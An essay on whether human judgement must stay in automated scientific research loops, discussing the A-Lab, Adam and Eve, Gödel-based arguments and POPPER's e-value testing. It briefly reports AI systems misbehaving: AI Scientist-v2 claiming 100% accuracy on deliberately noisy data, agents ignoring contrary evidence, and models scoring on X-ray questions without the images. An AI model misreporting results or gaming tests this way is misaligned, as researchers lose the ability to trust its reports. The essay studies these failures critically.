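# Must human judgement remain a permanent part of AI-driven scientific discovery?

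## The automated research loop and the claim in dispute

An automated research loop is a cycle in which software proposes a hypothesis, has it tested by simulation or experiment, interprets the result and chooses the next test. The idea predates today's language models. In the 2000s Ross King and colleagues built Adam, a robot that used logic to represent rival hypotheses about yeast genes, picked experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Its successor, Eve, ran a similar cycle to search for drug compounds. Other groups have since built similar loops for catalysts, proteins and battery materials, and some systems run the whole cycle on a computer.

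The dispute is over whether the research loop can ever run without people. Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that feedback from simulations and experiments is inherently ambiguous, so human judgement belongs in the loop "not as a temporary scaffold but as a permanent architectural component". King (2026) says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines can already carry out the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is integrating them.

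### One compound through the loop

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, is a good example because Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) published its decision rules in detail in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Over 17 days, it ran 353 experiments aimed at making 57 inorganic compounds, including the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉.

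A person or a program must first decide what is worth making. Software searched the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures, for compounds missing from the main database of experimental structures. People had set the limits of the search, which excluded radioactive, toxic or very scarce elements, all but certain families of compound, and anything likely to react with air. That left 146 candidates. The researchers picked 57 of them based on which ingredients were readily available. They checked availability by hand but thought a program could do it from suppliers' stock lists.

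The stability rating came from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method for approximating a compound's energy at absolute zero. A compound that could lower its energy by breaking up into other substances lies above the convex hull, and its height above the hull measures how unstable it is. The A-Lab's rule admitted compounds on the hull or less than 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom above it. This step requires deciding how wide a margin to allow and whether to trust the calculation for a given chemistry.

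Next, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five sets of ingredients per target, and a second model proposed temperatures. The researchers chose one averaged temperature for each target so that several recipes could share a furnace. Robot arms weighed, mixed, heated and ground the powders, while people refilled the stocks and cleared hardware faults. The decision at this stage is whether the experiment ran as intended. If the robot dispenses too little powder or the furnace is too cold, the run still produces a result, but for a different experiment from the one planned.

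An instrument then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, in which each crystalline substance, or phase, scatters X-rays at characteristic angles, producing a pattern of peaks. Characterisation means taking measurements to establish what a laboratory has made, and it involves choosing which ones to take and when to stop. The A-Lab took only an eight-minute diffraction scan. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to later platforms.

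To interpret the pattern, the A-Lab ran a neural network 100 times, each time with a random half of the connections in certain layers switched off. It took the most common phase as the answer and the share of runs that agreed as the confidence. A second program then used Rietveld refinement to fit a calculated pattern to the measured one. When the automatic fit was poor, a person did the analysis, so programs and people already shared the decision about what the powder contained.

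If the target made up more than half of the product, the search for a recipe ended. Otherwise, a planning program called ARROWS³ used data on which intermediate substances had formed to choose ingredients that would avoid the unhelpful ones. In the case of CaFe₂P₂O₉, the intermediates FePO₄ and Ca₃(PO₄)₂ left a driving force of only 8 meV per atom for the final reaction. A different route, through CaFe₃P₃O₁₃, left 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%. The software chose both what to try next and when to give up.

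The decision about what to claim comes after the loop stops. The A-Lab's designers made that decision, and their *Author Correction* later reduced the number of compounds they claimed the lab had made from 40 to 36.

In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify six kinds of decision that a laboratory can hand over to machines: getting access to the specimen, preparing it, selecting the experiment, acquiring the measurement, interpreting it and confirming the claim. They treat the scientific objective as an input from a person or institution. A laboratory can hand over any subset of the six. A scripted robot may prepare specimens and take measurements while people select experiments and interpret results, or an optimiser may select experiments while a person does the manual work. "Removing people from the loop" can therefore mean different things in two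 laboratories that both call themselves autonomous.

### Feedback, checks and oversight

Feedback is whatever a simulation or experiment returns to the loop, from a single score to a full set of measurements. Feedback is ambiguous when it fits two or more explanations that call for different next steps.

The A-Lab's failures show why the second half of that definition matters. Seventeen of the 57 targets never formed. The researchers attributed 11 of these failures to slow reactions, which more heat, more time or regrinding might fix. In another case an ingredient had evaporated, which calls for different ingredients. One target had melted into a glass. For three more, the stability calculation was probably wrong, and the sensible next step is to stop trying, since no recipe will produce an unstable compound. The last was already predicted to be less stable than competing compounds. A yield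 figure counts all 17 as the same result. The full diffraction pattern contains more information (a glass, for instance, has no sharp peaks), so how ambiguous the feedback is depends partly on how much of it reaches the loop. Xu and colleagues describe the same problem with single-number rewards, where a badly executed experiment and a badly chosen one both lower the score, and the score doesn't show whether the execution or the choice needs fixing.

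A full pattern can also be ambiguous. Diffraction records composition only indirectly, through structure, so two phases with the same crystal structure may have nearly the same peaks, and in a mixture the strong peaks of one phase can hide the weak peaks of another. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Dara*, describe a chemist who hopes to have made a solid solution, a single phase in which two compounds have blended. A mixture of the two separate compounds may fit the pattern about as well. Their software searches the plausible combinations of phases and lists every one that fits. Expert judgement or a further measurement is then needed to choose between them. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) describes a related problem with unexplained peaks, which may come from new physics or from contamination.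 Finding out which takes manual work that interrupts an otherwise automatic process.

An automated check is a procedure that accepts or rejects a result without a person deciding the case. The A-Lab's 50% rule is an example. Xu and colleagues describe a more elaborate check, which scores each trial against a threshold fixed in advance and classifies it as a valid positive, a valid negative, inconclusive, an execution failure, or "censored", meaning that the response is known only to lie within some interval. If a trial is inconclusive, such a check can order another test rather than accept or reject the result.

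Human judgement is a person's decision on what a result means, whether it is good enough, or what to do next. An automated check against a threshold usually involves human judgement too, because a person chose the threshold. That person made the judgement once, when setting the rule, and does not repeat it for each result.

Human oversight is a separate arrangement that gives people the information and authority to review, correct or stop the loop. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes such an arrangement in a chemical screen, where an AI agent ordered measurements, interpreted them and flagged failed sample transfers. The agent could not reach the instrument directly or change the limits of the campaign, and nothing ran until a researcher had approved it. The researchers kept oversight while handing most of the interpretation to the agent.

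### Noise and ambiguity

Experimental results are also noisy, and it is easy to run noise and ambiguity together. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably between replicate measurements. Repetition reduces it. Suppose a laboratory puts the target's share of a powder at 48%, with a random error of six percentage points, and its rule is to stop at 50%. The error of an average over n independent measurements shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so nine measurements bring the six points down to two, and a hundred bring them down to 0.6. By then random error no longer leaves much doubt about which side of the line the powder is on. (A systematic error, such as a miscalibrated balance, is just as large on the hundredth weighing as on the first.)

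Ambiguity is different because repetition alone does not resolve it, as a hypothetical case from Xu and colleagues illustrates. A robot is commanded to dispense 200 microlitres. Half the time it delivers 200 and half the time 188, and the reaction works at 200 and fails at 188. If the laboratory records only the command and the outcome, a thousand repetitions will give a very precise estimate of the success rate, one half. But the record would be the same if every delivery were perfect and the reaction itself were erratic, in which case repairing the pipette would waste time. Weighing each delivery distinguishes the two explanations after a handful of trials.

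Xu and colleagues state the general condition. Write H for the history of the campaign so far, a for an experiment the laboratory is able to run, R for the record that comes back, and θ₁ and θ₂ for two rival mechanisms. The laboratory cannot tell the mechanisms apart if

p(R | H, a, θ₁) = p(R | H, a, θ₂)

for every feasible experiment and every history it could reach. Bayes' rule shows why. Each new record multiplies the odds between θ₁ and θ₂ by the ratio of these two probabilities, the ratio is always 1, and so the odds stay where they started however many experiments the laboratory runs and however cleverly it picks them. Only a new kind of measurement, a new intervention or a further assumption can move them. Where the two mechanisms predict slightly different records, repetition does help, though it may take more trials than the budget allows.

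Whether the condition holds depends on the list of feasible experiments. Feedback that stays ambiguous in a laboratory without a balance may be clear in one that has a balance. The condition does not depend on who reads the record, so a person limited to the same measurements and assumptions is as stuck as the program. A person might make progress by using knowledge the program lacks or by thinking of a test outside the list, and much of the disagreement is about whether software can do that too.

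### Systems that compute and systems that handle matter

An AI scientist is a system that carries out most or all steps of the loop, by computation alone or with a laboratory. A self-driving laboratory is a robotic laboratory whose software selects, runs and analyses experiments within a set domain. Adam is both, but King points out that a self-driving laboratory can optimise a yield without forming an explicit hypothesis. Feedback also differs between fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

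In late 2026, systems that work only on computers search the literature, write and run code, analyse data and draft papers. Fang and colleagues report that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but that the complete loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the A-Lab in which language-model agents spot anomalous samples, suggest causes and propose follow-up experiments. The system made and measured 352 samples of possible battery materials, though people still sealed samples by hand before diffraction. The number of samples that met both quality criteria rose from one in the agents' first 75 proposals to four in their last 75.

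### What "must remain" could mean

According to *Physical AI* (2026), people in deployed AI-driven laboratories still set the objectives, rank the hypotheses and decide which evidence to accept. This current practice is compatible with three quite different claims about whether human judgement must remain.

One version of the claim is that no machine could ever do without people. Failures by today's systems hardly support it, because it covers all possible machines. It needs an argument that, in principle, a person can do some step of the loop that no program could. A single machine that ran the loop reliably without people would refute it, at least for the field it worked in. Duraisamy's word "permanent" suggests this version, although he also grants that his proposed system could in principle run autonomously.

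Another claim is that present machines cannot do without people. The relevant evidence is measured performance, such as how often a program misreads results that experts read correctly, or how many of its findings are replicated elsewhere. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports one such test, in which Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University planted noise in a dataset so that a perfect score was impossible. The system under test, AI Scientist-v2, sometimes reported 100% accuracy anyway. That is good evidence against trusting that system unsupervised, but it cannot show that the need for people is permanent, because a repaired version or a better model could pass the same test.

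The last claim is that people should keep making the decision even if machines could make it. King leaves room for this when he notes that a highly capable system may work under close supervision for reasons of safety or law. Better test scores do not refute this claim, but they make acting on it less worthwhile, because waiting for a person then delays each decision with little gain in accuracy. The relevant evidence is about how much harm a wrong decision does, who suffers it, who answers for it, and whether the people in charge would catch the error.

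## The case that human judgement is permanent

Duraisamy, who works on computational science at the University of Michigan, makes his argument for permanence in a short passage on the limitations of his own proposed system. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Experiments return signals that are sparse, noisy and often contradictory.
2. The same bad result can have several causes. A failed synthesis may come from miscalibrated equipment, from an error in the model behind the experiment, or from the compound being chemically impossible.
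3. The system has to learn something different in each case.
4. Turning feedback into changes to the system's models is therefore inherently ambiguous.
5. So human judgement is indispensable, and "not as a temporary scaffold" but permanently.

The first three steps are hard to dispute after the A-Lab's 17 failures, which had several causes and called for different responses. The word "inherently" is harder to defend. Duraisamy locates the ambiguity in the feedback itself in his abstract, but in his passage on limitations he locates it in the processing of feedback into changes to a model, which covers more. If a synthesis fails in one furnace, a system that learns only that the recipe fails in that furnace may have learned nothing useful to another laboratory. If it instead learns that the compound does not form, it may have discarded a good target. Duraisamy is right that one result can't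 settle how widely the lesson applies, but a program can order a run in a second furnace, which might settle it.

Just before this passage, he grants that his system could in principle run autonomously, through well-defined interfaces between its parts, although he expects people to play a key role. Taken literally, that concession conflicts with the passage, because a system that can run without people does not need them.

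There are two ways to reconcile them. First, "run" may mean only that the cycle keeps going. The A-Lab would have kept going if nobody had redone the poor fits to its diffraction patterns, but it would have recorded more wrong answers. On that reading, people are indispensable for doing the work well, which is a claim about error rates, and error rates can change. Second, "in principle" may describe an ideal system, while "permanent" describes any system that somebody will actually build, which makes the claim a forecast. Neither reading implies that no machine could do the job.

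His own design adds to the conflict. It includes a memory that holds competing hypotheses, a layer that sends testable claims to experiment and lowers the system's confidence when a prediction fails, and a way to recognise when anomalies call for rebuilding a theory instead of patching it. If those parts worked as he describes, they would do much of the diagnosis he reserves for people. In his closing summary, he makes the more modest claim that human steering is needed where ambiguity and value trade-offs dominate.

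### Irreducibility, Gödel and Penrose

Duraisamy also appeals to some general limits on computation. These might give a reason to think that no program could ever take over from people, which the passage on feedback does not provide.

Stephen Wolfram calls some processes computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting what they do, even when their rules are simple and fully known. To learn what such a process does at step one million, you have to work through the million steps. Wolfram's essay *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), which Duraisamy cites, describes training a neural network on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. The network predicted the simple behaviour well but got the complicated behaviour only roughly right. Wolfram thinks science succeeds in "pockets" where shortcuts exist,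 and Duraisamy adds that scientists mostly have to find those pockets by experiment.

If Wolfram's argument about computational irreducibility holds, somebody or something must run the experiment. That limit doesn't determine who must read the result, because Wolfram applies it to people and AI systems alike. His retrospective on *A New Kind of Science* describes a simple cellular automaton, the airflow in a hurricane and the processes in his own brain as computationally equivalent. If he's right, neither a chemist nor a program can work out the outcome of an irreducible reaction faster than the reaction produces it.

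By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system (a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements) that is strong enough to do a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Duraisamy takes this, together with irreducibility, to guarantee that no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature. That conclusion goes well beyond a theorem about proofs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes that many applications of this kind are controversial. Even if the conclusion is sound, it would show only that a discovery system needs experiments, which is the main use Duraisamy makes of it, and not that the system needs people. A robotic laboratory already does experiments, since it heats real powder and measures what comes out, so it isn't purely computational.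 Questions such as whether a furnace ran cold are also not undecidable statements of arithmetic, and a thermometer can be used to answer them.

Gödel's theorem supports the case for human judgement only if its limits don't apply to people. Alan Turing (1950), who had proved a related limit on digital computers, replied that others had asserted this exemption "without any sort of proof". He added that a person who outdoes a machine on one question has outdone only that machine, since another may answer correctly, and that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pride in this.

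Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, tried to prove that minds are essentially different from machines. For any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that amounts to "this formula is unprovable in the system". The machine can't prove the formula, so the formula is true, and Lucas argued that we can see it's true. But we can see this only if we know that the machine is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish that for a machine complicated enough to model a human mind.

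Duraisamy cites the physicist Roger Penrose for the view that human insight transcends algorithms. Penrose applied the argument to the reasoner herself. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes the steps from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Suppose a formal system F captures a mathematician's powers of reasoning. She knows that she is sound, roughly that she never proves anything false, so she knows that F is sound. She knows the same of F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F, so she knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. She therefore knows something that the system supposed to capture her reasoning can't prove, and the supposition must be false.

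Everything here rests on her knowing that she is sound. Gödel's second theorem rules out a consistent system of this kind proving even its own consistency. If the mathematician were F, then, she could not have proved that she was sound, and to insist that she knows it anyway comes close to assuming that she isn't F. (Mathematicians also make mistakes, which is awkward for the premise in a more ordinary way.)

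If Penrose's argument succeeded, it would prove much more than the other two appeals, because it would separate people from every possible program. But recognising the truth of a Gödel sentence is a strange and specialised ability, and nobody has shown that a chemist uses it when she works out that an ingredient evaporated. Programs already do many things that people do by insight.

### What present systems lack

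In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (May 2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues criticise AI scientists built from language models. They base their case on how developers train and deploy these systems, not on a theorem about minds. They argue that larger models and better surrounding software won't fix the problems. They exclude mathematics, because a proof assistant can verify a result or return a detailed error within seconds, whereas an attempted synthesis can take months and still need interpreting. They also state that they do not claim AI scientists are impossible. "Not built for" should therefore be read as a complaint about design, which leaves open whether any part of it would still apply after a redesign.

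Their criticism of benchmarks doesn't show that human judgement must be permanent, because better tests would resolve it. They cite models that reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without being given the X-rays, presumably by exploiting patterns in the wording. That is a reason to distrust claims based on those tests. An evaluation they cite by Ríos-García and colleagues is more worrying. It covered more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs, and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26%. Agents like these should not be left to interpret ambiguous results without supervision. But Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the software around it for 1.5%, which suggests that a differently trained model could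 do better.

The loss of diversity is harder to assess. After their initial training, language models are usually trained further to give answers people prefer, and Bisht and colleagues argue that this pushes the models' hypotheses toward consensus. They tested 12 models from four providers on 50 papers about AI for materials and 52 biology papers. They had each model read each paper and propose new hypotheses ten times, then converted the answers into vectors and measured their similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. On the materials papers, the similarity was 0.64 between answers from different providers and 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. On the biology papers, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Asking ten models instead of one raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses from 2.9 to 3.6 for materials and from 2.6 to 3.1 for biology.

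This matters to a laboratory that consults several models to get independent opinions. However, the scores compare models only with other models, so on their own they don't show whether ten chemists given the same paper would have varied more in their answers. The experiment also doesn't isolate the cause, and Bisht and colleagues say only that the convergence is consistent with their explanation. They also describe training methods meant to preserve the range of people's preferences, which makes the convergence a defect of present systems.

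Models' lack of knowledge about failed experiments is also a defect, and the best example given by those who think human judgement is permanent shows how to repair it. Journals mostly publish what worked, so a model trained on them rarely sees the recipes that chemists tried and dropped. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed syntheses and used it to predict the conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. Its choices outperformed those of experienced chemists, whose advantage had lasted only while models lacked the records of failures.

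Bisht and colleagues also worry that a system trained on the existing literature will dismiss whatever contradicts it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out for periodic crystals. They say a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding. They may be right, but many crystallographers were hostile to it for years, until the discovery of quasicrystals (ordered solids whose structure never exactly repeats) explained the pattern. Shechtman's persistence shows that some people can hold on to an anomaly against the consensus, but not that people in general do, or that a program couldn't.

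Problem selection and tacit knowledge look more durable. Bisht and colleagues give the example of solid battery electrolytes, which carry ions between a battery's electrodes. A program can generate candidates with high ionic conductivity, but somebody first has to decide whether the field is being held back by conductivity, stability at the electrodes or ease of manufacture. They fear that AI pulls this choice toward whatever is easy to measure. They cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. Because those scientists chose their own problems, the study is evidence that AI tools can distort human judgement as well as that the judgement is needed. Even here, Bisht and colleagues propose training AI systems on public peer reviews and reviews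 of research proposals as a remedy.

The paper gives good reasons to keep people in the loop with the AI systems of 2026, but by its own standards, nothing in it establishes a limit on all machines.

### From "ambiguous" to "human"

If a chemist took over the failed synthesis from the program, she would have the same diffraction pattern, furnace log and three explanations. The difficulty of deciding which assumption to blame is called Duhem's problem, and philosophers first raised it about human scientists. A program could in principle run any available test that would separate the explanations, and without such a test the chemist would be as stuck as the program was. So the ambiguity of the result is not by itself a reason to hand it to her.

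The argument also needs the premise that people have something that helps them with ambiguous feedback, and that machines must always lack both that thing and any adequate substitute for it. Plenty of researchers accept the first half of this premise without the second. Nina Miolane, in a 2025 essay republished by Long Now, argues that AI still needs people to steer it in biomedical imaging, where data are scarce and the details that matter in some microscope images are 100 times weaker than the noise. She thinks AI may be able to lead the work in parts of chemistry and materials science, where feedback is easier to get. Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, describe a system for drafting machine-learning papers that is meant to need at most ten human interventions. They keep people involved because no automatic score reliably captures the value of research, but a footnote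 adds "Yet" to their statement that they aren't trying to automate the whole path from idea to article.

Duraisamy credits people with non-computational insight, value judgements, and the ability to find their way through paradigm shifts, when the standards for judging a theory change along with the theory. The claim about insight depends on Penrose's argument. People do navigate paradigm shifts, but these shifts divide human scientists too, and showing that machines can never navigate them would take a separate argument. Other abilities have been proposed as distinctively human, some more plausibly than others.

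Tacit skill is the obvious reason to think human judgement is permanent. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher, argued that some knowledge can't be put into words, and Bisht and colleagues apply the idea to the laboratory. An experienced researcher can see that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to explain fully how she knows. In battery research, she may recognise that a conductivity reading reflects the shape of the sample rather than the material. This skill matters when feedback is ambiguous, because she can tell apart explanations that a program trained on published papers can't distinguish. If she can't write the skill down, training the program on more papers won't teach it.

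But a skill that nobody can write down may still be learnable from examples, which is presumably how she learned it. Turing addressed a similar argument, that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He separated "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously follow, from "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that apply to her whether she knows them or not. A lack of complete rules of conduct doesn't show that there are no such laws. A neural network can likewise learn to sort images without anybody writing out the rules. Bisht and colleagues suggest recording experiments on video, with notes by experienced researchers, which would be expensive and hard to standardise. Defenders of tacit skill can fairly say that much of this knowledge may never be recorded, and the cost of recording it would then keep people useful for a long time.

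Another argument for permanence is that a person physically present at the apparatus can notice things the log doesn't record. She can hear that a pump sounds wrong, see condensation under a lid, or pick up a vial and find that the powder has stuck to the side. When the records fit two mechanisms equally well, as in the case described earlier, she can add an experiment that distinguishes between them. Duraisamy similarly argues that passively observing data can't show what happens under intervention, and that this knowledge requires interacting with the world or with a reliable causal model of it.

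This argument is better than it first appears, since designers of automated laboratories can't foresee everything that will go wrong, and a person with hands and eyes can notice and respond to many kinds of problems. Still, a sensor could record each thing the person notices, once somebody thought to install it. A machine with enough senses and the freedom to explore would have the same advantage. The argument shows that a discovery system needs rich and flexible contact with its apparatus, but it doesn't explain why that contact has to be human.

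Bisht and colleagues answer the objection that human scientists are biased and often wrong by appealing to membership of a scientific community, which doesn't depend on what any one person can do. They say the fair comparison is between an AI system and science as a whole, with its peer review, replication, adversarial collaboration and reputational damage for people who get things wrong. On this view, a chemist's reading of an ambiguous pattern deserves trust because rivals with different hunches will attack it, and because she has something to lose. The Shechtman case then reflects rather better on human judgement, since the community resisted his claim but eventually accepted it. Replacing the rivals with copies of one model, or with 12 models that produce similar judgements, would remove much of this protection against error.

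The similarity between models is a good reason to want independent critics, but not obviously human ones, because it was measured in particular systems and other training might reduce it. Accountability is harder to replace, since it's unclear what a program would lose by being wrong. But the scientific community does most of its correcting after a result has left the laboratory. If the community makes results trustworthy, people might be needed as reviewers and replicators but not inside each research loop.

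The strongest case for permanence is that people decide what science is for, which doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything. Wolfram has spent decades using computers to explore simple programs, and he says they have found results he could never have constructed himself. Yet he holds that human choices make some of those results interesting, and that nothing in the space of possible computations does. He allows that a society of AIs might follow its own paths, but thinks that what people call science depends on what matters to people. Even a machine that diagnosed failed syntheses better than any chemist would not be entitled to decide that better batteries are worth more to us than better superconductors. It might predict our choice, but the prediction would be right only if we made that choice.

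However, this defence supports a different conclusion from Duraisamy's, because a person could state the aim of the research and take no further part in it. Saying what the research is for is a different task from working out why the powder didn't react. Wolfram himself says that once somebody has set a major objective, such as reversing ageing, reaching it is at least conceptually like finding a proof or a way to make a chemical.

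However, it may be unwise for people to leave for good, because the aims of an investigation can change. Bisht and colleagues point out that the right measure of success changes with what the investigation finds. A team looking for a highly conductive electrolyte may find that its best candidate degrades against the electrode, and have to decide how much conductivity to give up for a longer life. The team can't settle that with more diffraction data or a better diagnosis of the failure. Deciding how much evidence is enough may also involve value judgements. So if people are needed because they set the purposes, they need to come back when a result changes what is worth pursuing. That might happen every week in an exploratory project, but almost never in a campaign to raise the yield of one known compound.

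## The case that automated checking can suffice

People may have to decide what research is for, but King thinks machines can also take over interpreting the results. He grants in his August 2026 survey that nobody has yet combined the automated components into a single system with the breadth of a first-rate human scientist.

King calls this a problem of integration, which makes it sound easier than it is. He describes many things that can go wrong between the components. A program may translate a sound experimental design into the wrong instructions for an instrument, a robot may issue the right command and then fail physically, or a statistical analysis may be correct but answer the wrong question. Any of these can produce a bad result that looks like evidence against the hypothesis. Much of the ambiguity that worries Duraisamy therefore comes from the integration work that King agrees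 is unfinished.

King is optimistic partly because, as he puts it, "nature is honest". In business or war an opponent may plant false information, but a yeast cell doesn't change its behaviour to mislead whoever is studying it. He accepts that observations are noisy and that experiments can give ambiguous results. Still, a test that separates two explanations today should go on separating them tomorrow, so a program that can run enough of the right tests ought to make progress. (This argument doesn't cover the software that searches for answers, which can produce misleading results in ways that nature doesn't.)

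### How Adam and Eve chose their experiments

King's general answer to ambiguous feedback is to weigh rival hypotheses, as Adam did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that yeast has a certain enzyme but biologists don't know which gene encodes it. They give gene A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. A strain that lacks the right gene should grow only when it is fed the substance the enzyme makes. Biologists call such a strain an auxotroph. Adam's experiments were growth tests of this kind.

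Suppose also that the growth test is right nine times out of ten. The robot tests a strain lacking A and records no growth without the supplement. That reading had a 0.9 chance if A is the gene, and a 0.1 chance if B or C is. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, which rescale to 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 so that they add up to 1. Testing A first was a good choice because the two possible readings were equally likely beforehand. A test of C would probably have shown growth and changed the probabilities less. Growing ordinary yeast would have changed nothing, since all three hypotheses predict the same growth.

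Experiments also cost money and time. King writes the ideal plan as

V(H) = min over e of [ c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H) · V(H after e and o) ]

where H is the current set of hypotheses with their probabilities, c(e) is the cost of experiment e, and the sum runs over its possible outcomes o. V(H) is the expected cost of finishing the job. The laboratory pays for one experiment and then pays whatever the job still costs after each outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is. V falls to zero when no hypotheses are left that need separating. Finding the cheapest plan exactly takes too much computation in general, so practical systems use shortcuts, such as picking whichever experiment should reduce the uncertainty most. King reports that in 2004 his group's robot chose experiments about as well as people did, and much more efficiently than choosing at random or always running the cheapest.

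Eve learned from each round of screening which drug compounds to try next, rather than testing explicit rival explanations. In a later project, two experimental teams used Eve to test claims from published papers on breast cancer cells. They found significant evidence that 43 claims were repeatable, and evidence that 22 held up when the conditions changed.

People supplied much of this. They chose the field, encoded the background biology and decided what the robots could do and measure. Adam could choose among growth experiments, and Eve among compounds and assay conditions, but neither could decide that the problem called for a different kind of measurement. King says that researchers have paid relatively little attention to automating the invention of experiments. This leaves a serious gap in his argument, because when none of the available tests can distinguish between two explanations,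 someone has to devise a new one.

The list of hypotheses can also be incomplete. Suppose the gene is really D, which isn't on the list. The robot tests strains lacking A, B and C, and all three grow normally. Under each hypothesis, one of those results had a probability of 0.1 and the other two had a probability of 0.9, so Bayes' rule multiplies all three hypotheses' probabilities by the same 0.081. After rescaling, they return to their starting values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even though the results are some evidence that all three hypotheses are wrong.

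King knows about this problem and thinks scientific lists of hypotheses are generally incomplete. He recommends checking whether even the best hypothesis predicted the data well. Here the three readings together had only an 8.1% chance under each hypothesis on the list. If a second round gave the same readings, the chance of both rounds would be below 1%. A program can detect that without help. Coming up with D is harder, and King says current systems rarely rebuild the concepts they start with.

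King acknowledges that people are still better at choosing important questions, noticing that somebody has framed a problem wrongly, using tacit laboratory knowledge, improvising, recognising when an anomaly matters, inventing instruments and accepting responsibility for the consequences. A laboratory needs several of these abilities when its feedback is ambiguous. King calls the items on his list "present tendencies rather than permanent boundaries", and he may well be right about improvising or spotting anomalies, since better machines could close the gap. But responsibility isn't a skill in the same sense. Elsewhere in the survey, he says that an AI system can estimate how much uncertainty an answer would remove but can't determine on its own which human needs should come first. So even on King's account, part of the list looks permanent, though not the part about interpreting results.

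### POPPER and the arithmetic of evidence

Adam's method needs a list of rivals and a starting probability for each. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system that needs neither. They named it POPPER after Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should test theories by trying to refute them. (King thinks Popper was wrong to reject the idea that evidence can make a hypothesis more probable.)

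Researchers had tried to automate falsification before POPPER. In *AIGS*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a system in which one AI agent identified factors that might explain an experimental result, then reran the experiment without one of them to see whether the result changed. They tested it on three machine-learning tasks and judged its output below the standard of experienced researchers. POPPER adds a statistical rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough.

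POPPER starts from a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", an immune signalling protein. The null hypothesis is that ZAP70 does not regulate it. A language-model agent then proposes something measurable that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, for example that ZAP70's activity doesn't rise and fall with that of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. The agent has access to the names of the rows and columns in the available datasets, but not the data. It criticises and revises its proposed test, and another language model scores how relevant the test is to the main hypothesis. POPPER discards tests that score too low.

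A different agent writes and runs the code for the test and returns a p-value, the probability of getting data at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. If the product reaches a preset threshold, POPPER classifies the hypothesis as validated. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a set limit.

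An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as what you get back from a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, you can't expect to make money, so if you keep getting back far more than you staked, the null hypothesis starts to look doubtful.

POPPER converts a p-value, p, into an e-value using the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1. When κ is 0.5, this is e = 0.5/√p. If the null hypothesis is true, an exact p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is the integral of 0.5/√p from 0 to 1, which is 1.

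Multiplying e-values is like staking all your winnings on the next test. Each bet is fair at best given everything you knew when you placed it, whatever the earlier bets returned, so the average of the product stays at or below 1. Choosing when to stop can't push the average above 1, because you can base that decision only on results you have already seen.

A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can't reach 20 more than 5% of the time, because those occasions alone would push the average above 1. So if the program stops as soon as the product reaches 20, it will wrongly reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, however many tests it was prepared to run. Ordinary p-values don't give this guarantee. A laboratory that ran up to 20 independent tests and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 would have a 64% chance of finding one even if the null hypothesis were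 true.

Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0625, which convert to e-values of 2.5, 5 and 2. After two tests the product is 12.5, below the threshold of 20, so the program runs a third, which raises the product to 25. The third p-value wouldn't be significant on its own at the usual 5% level, but it still adds to the evidence. Any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and reduces the evidence. The freedom to stop at any time also makes the standard stricter, since a single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 to reach 20 by itself.

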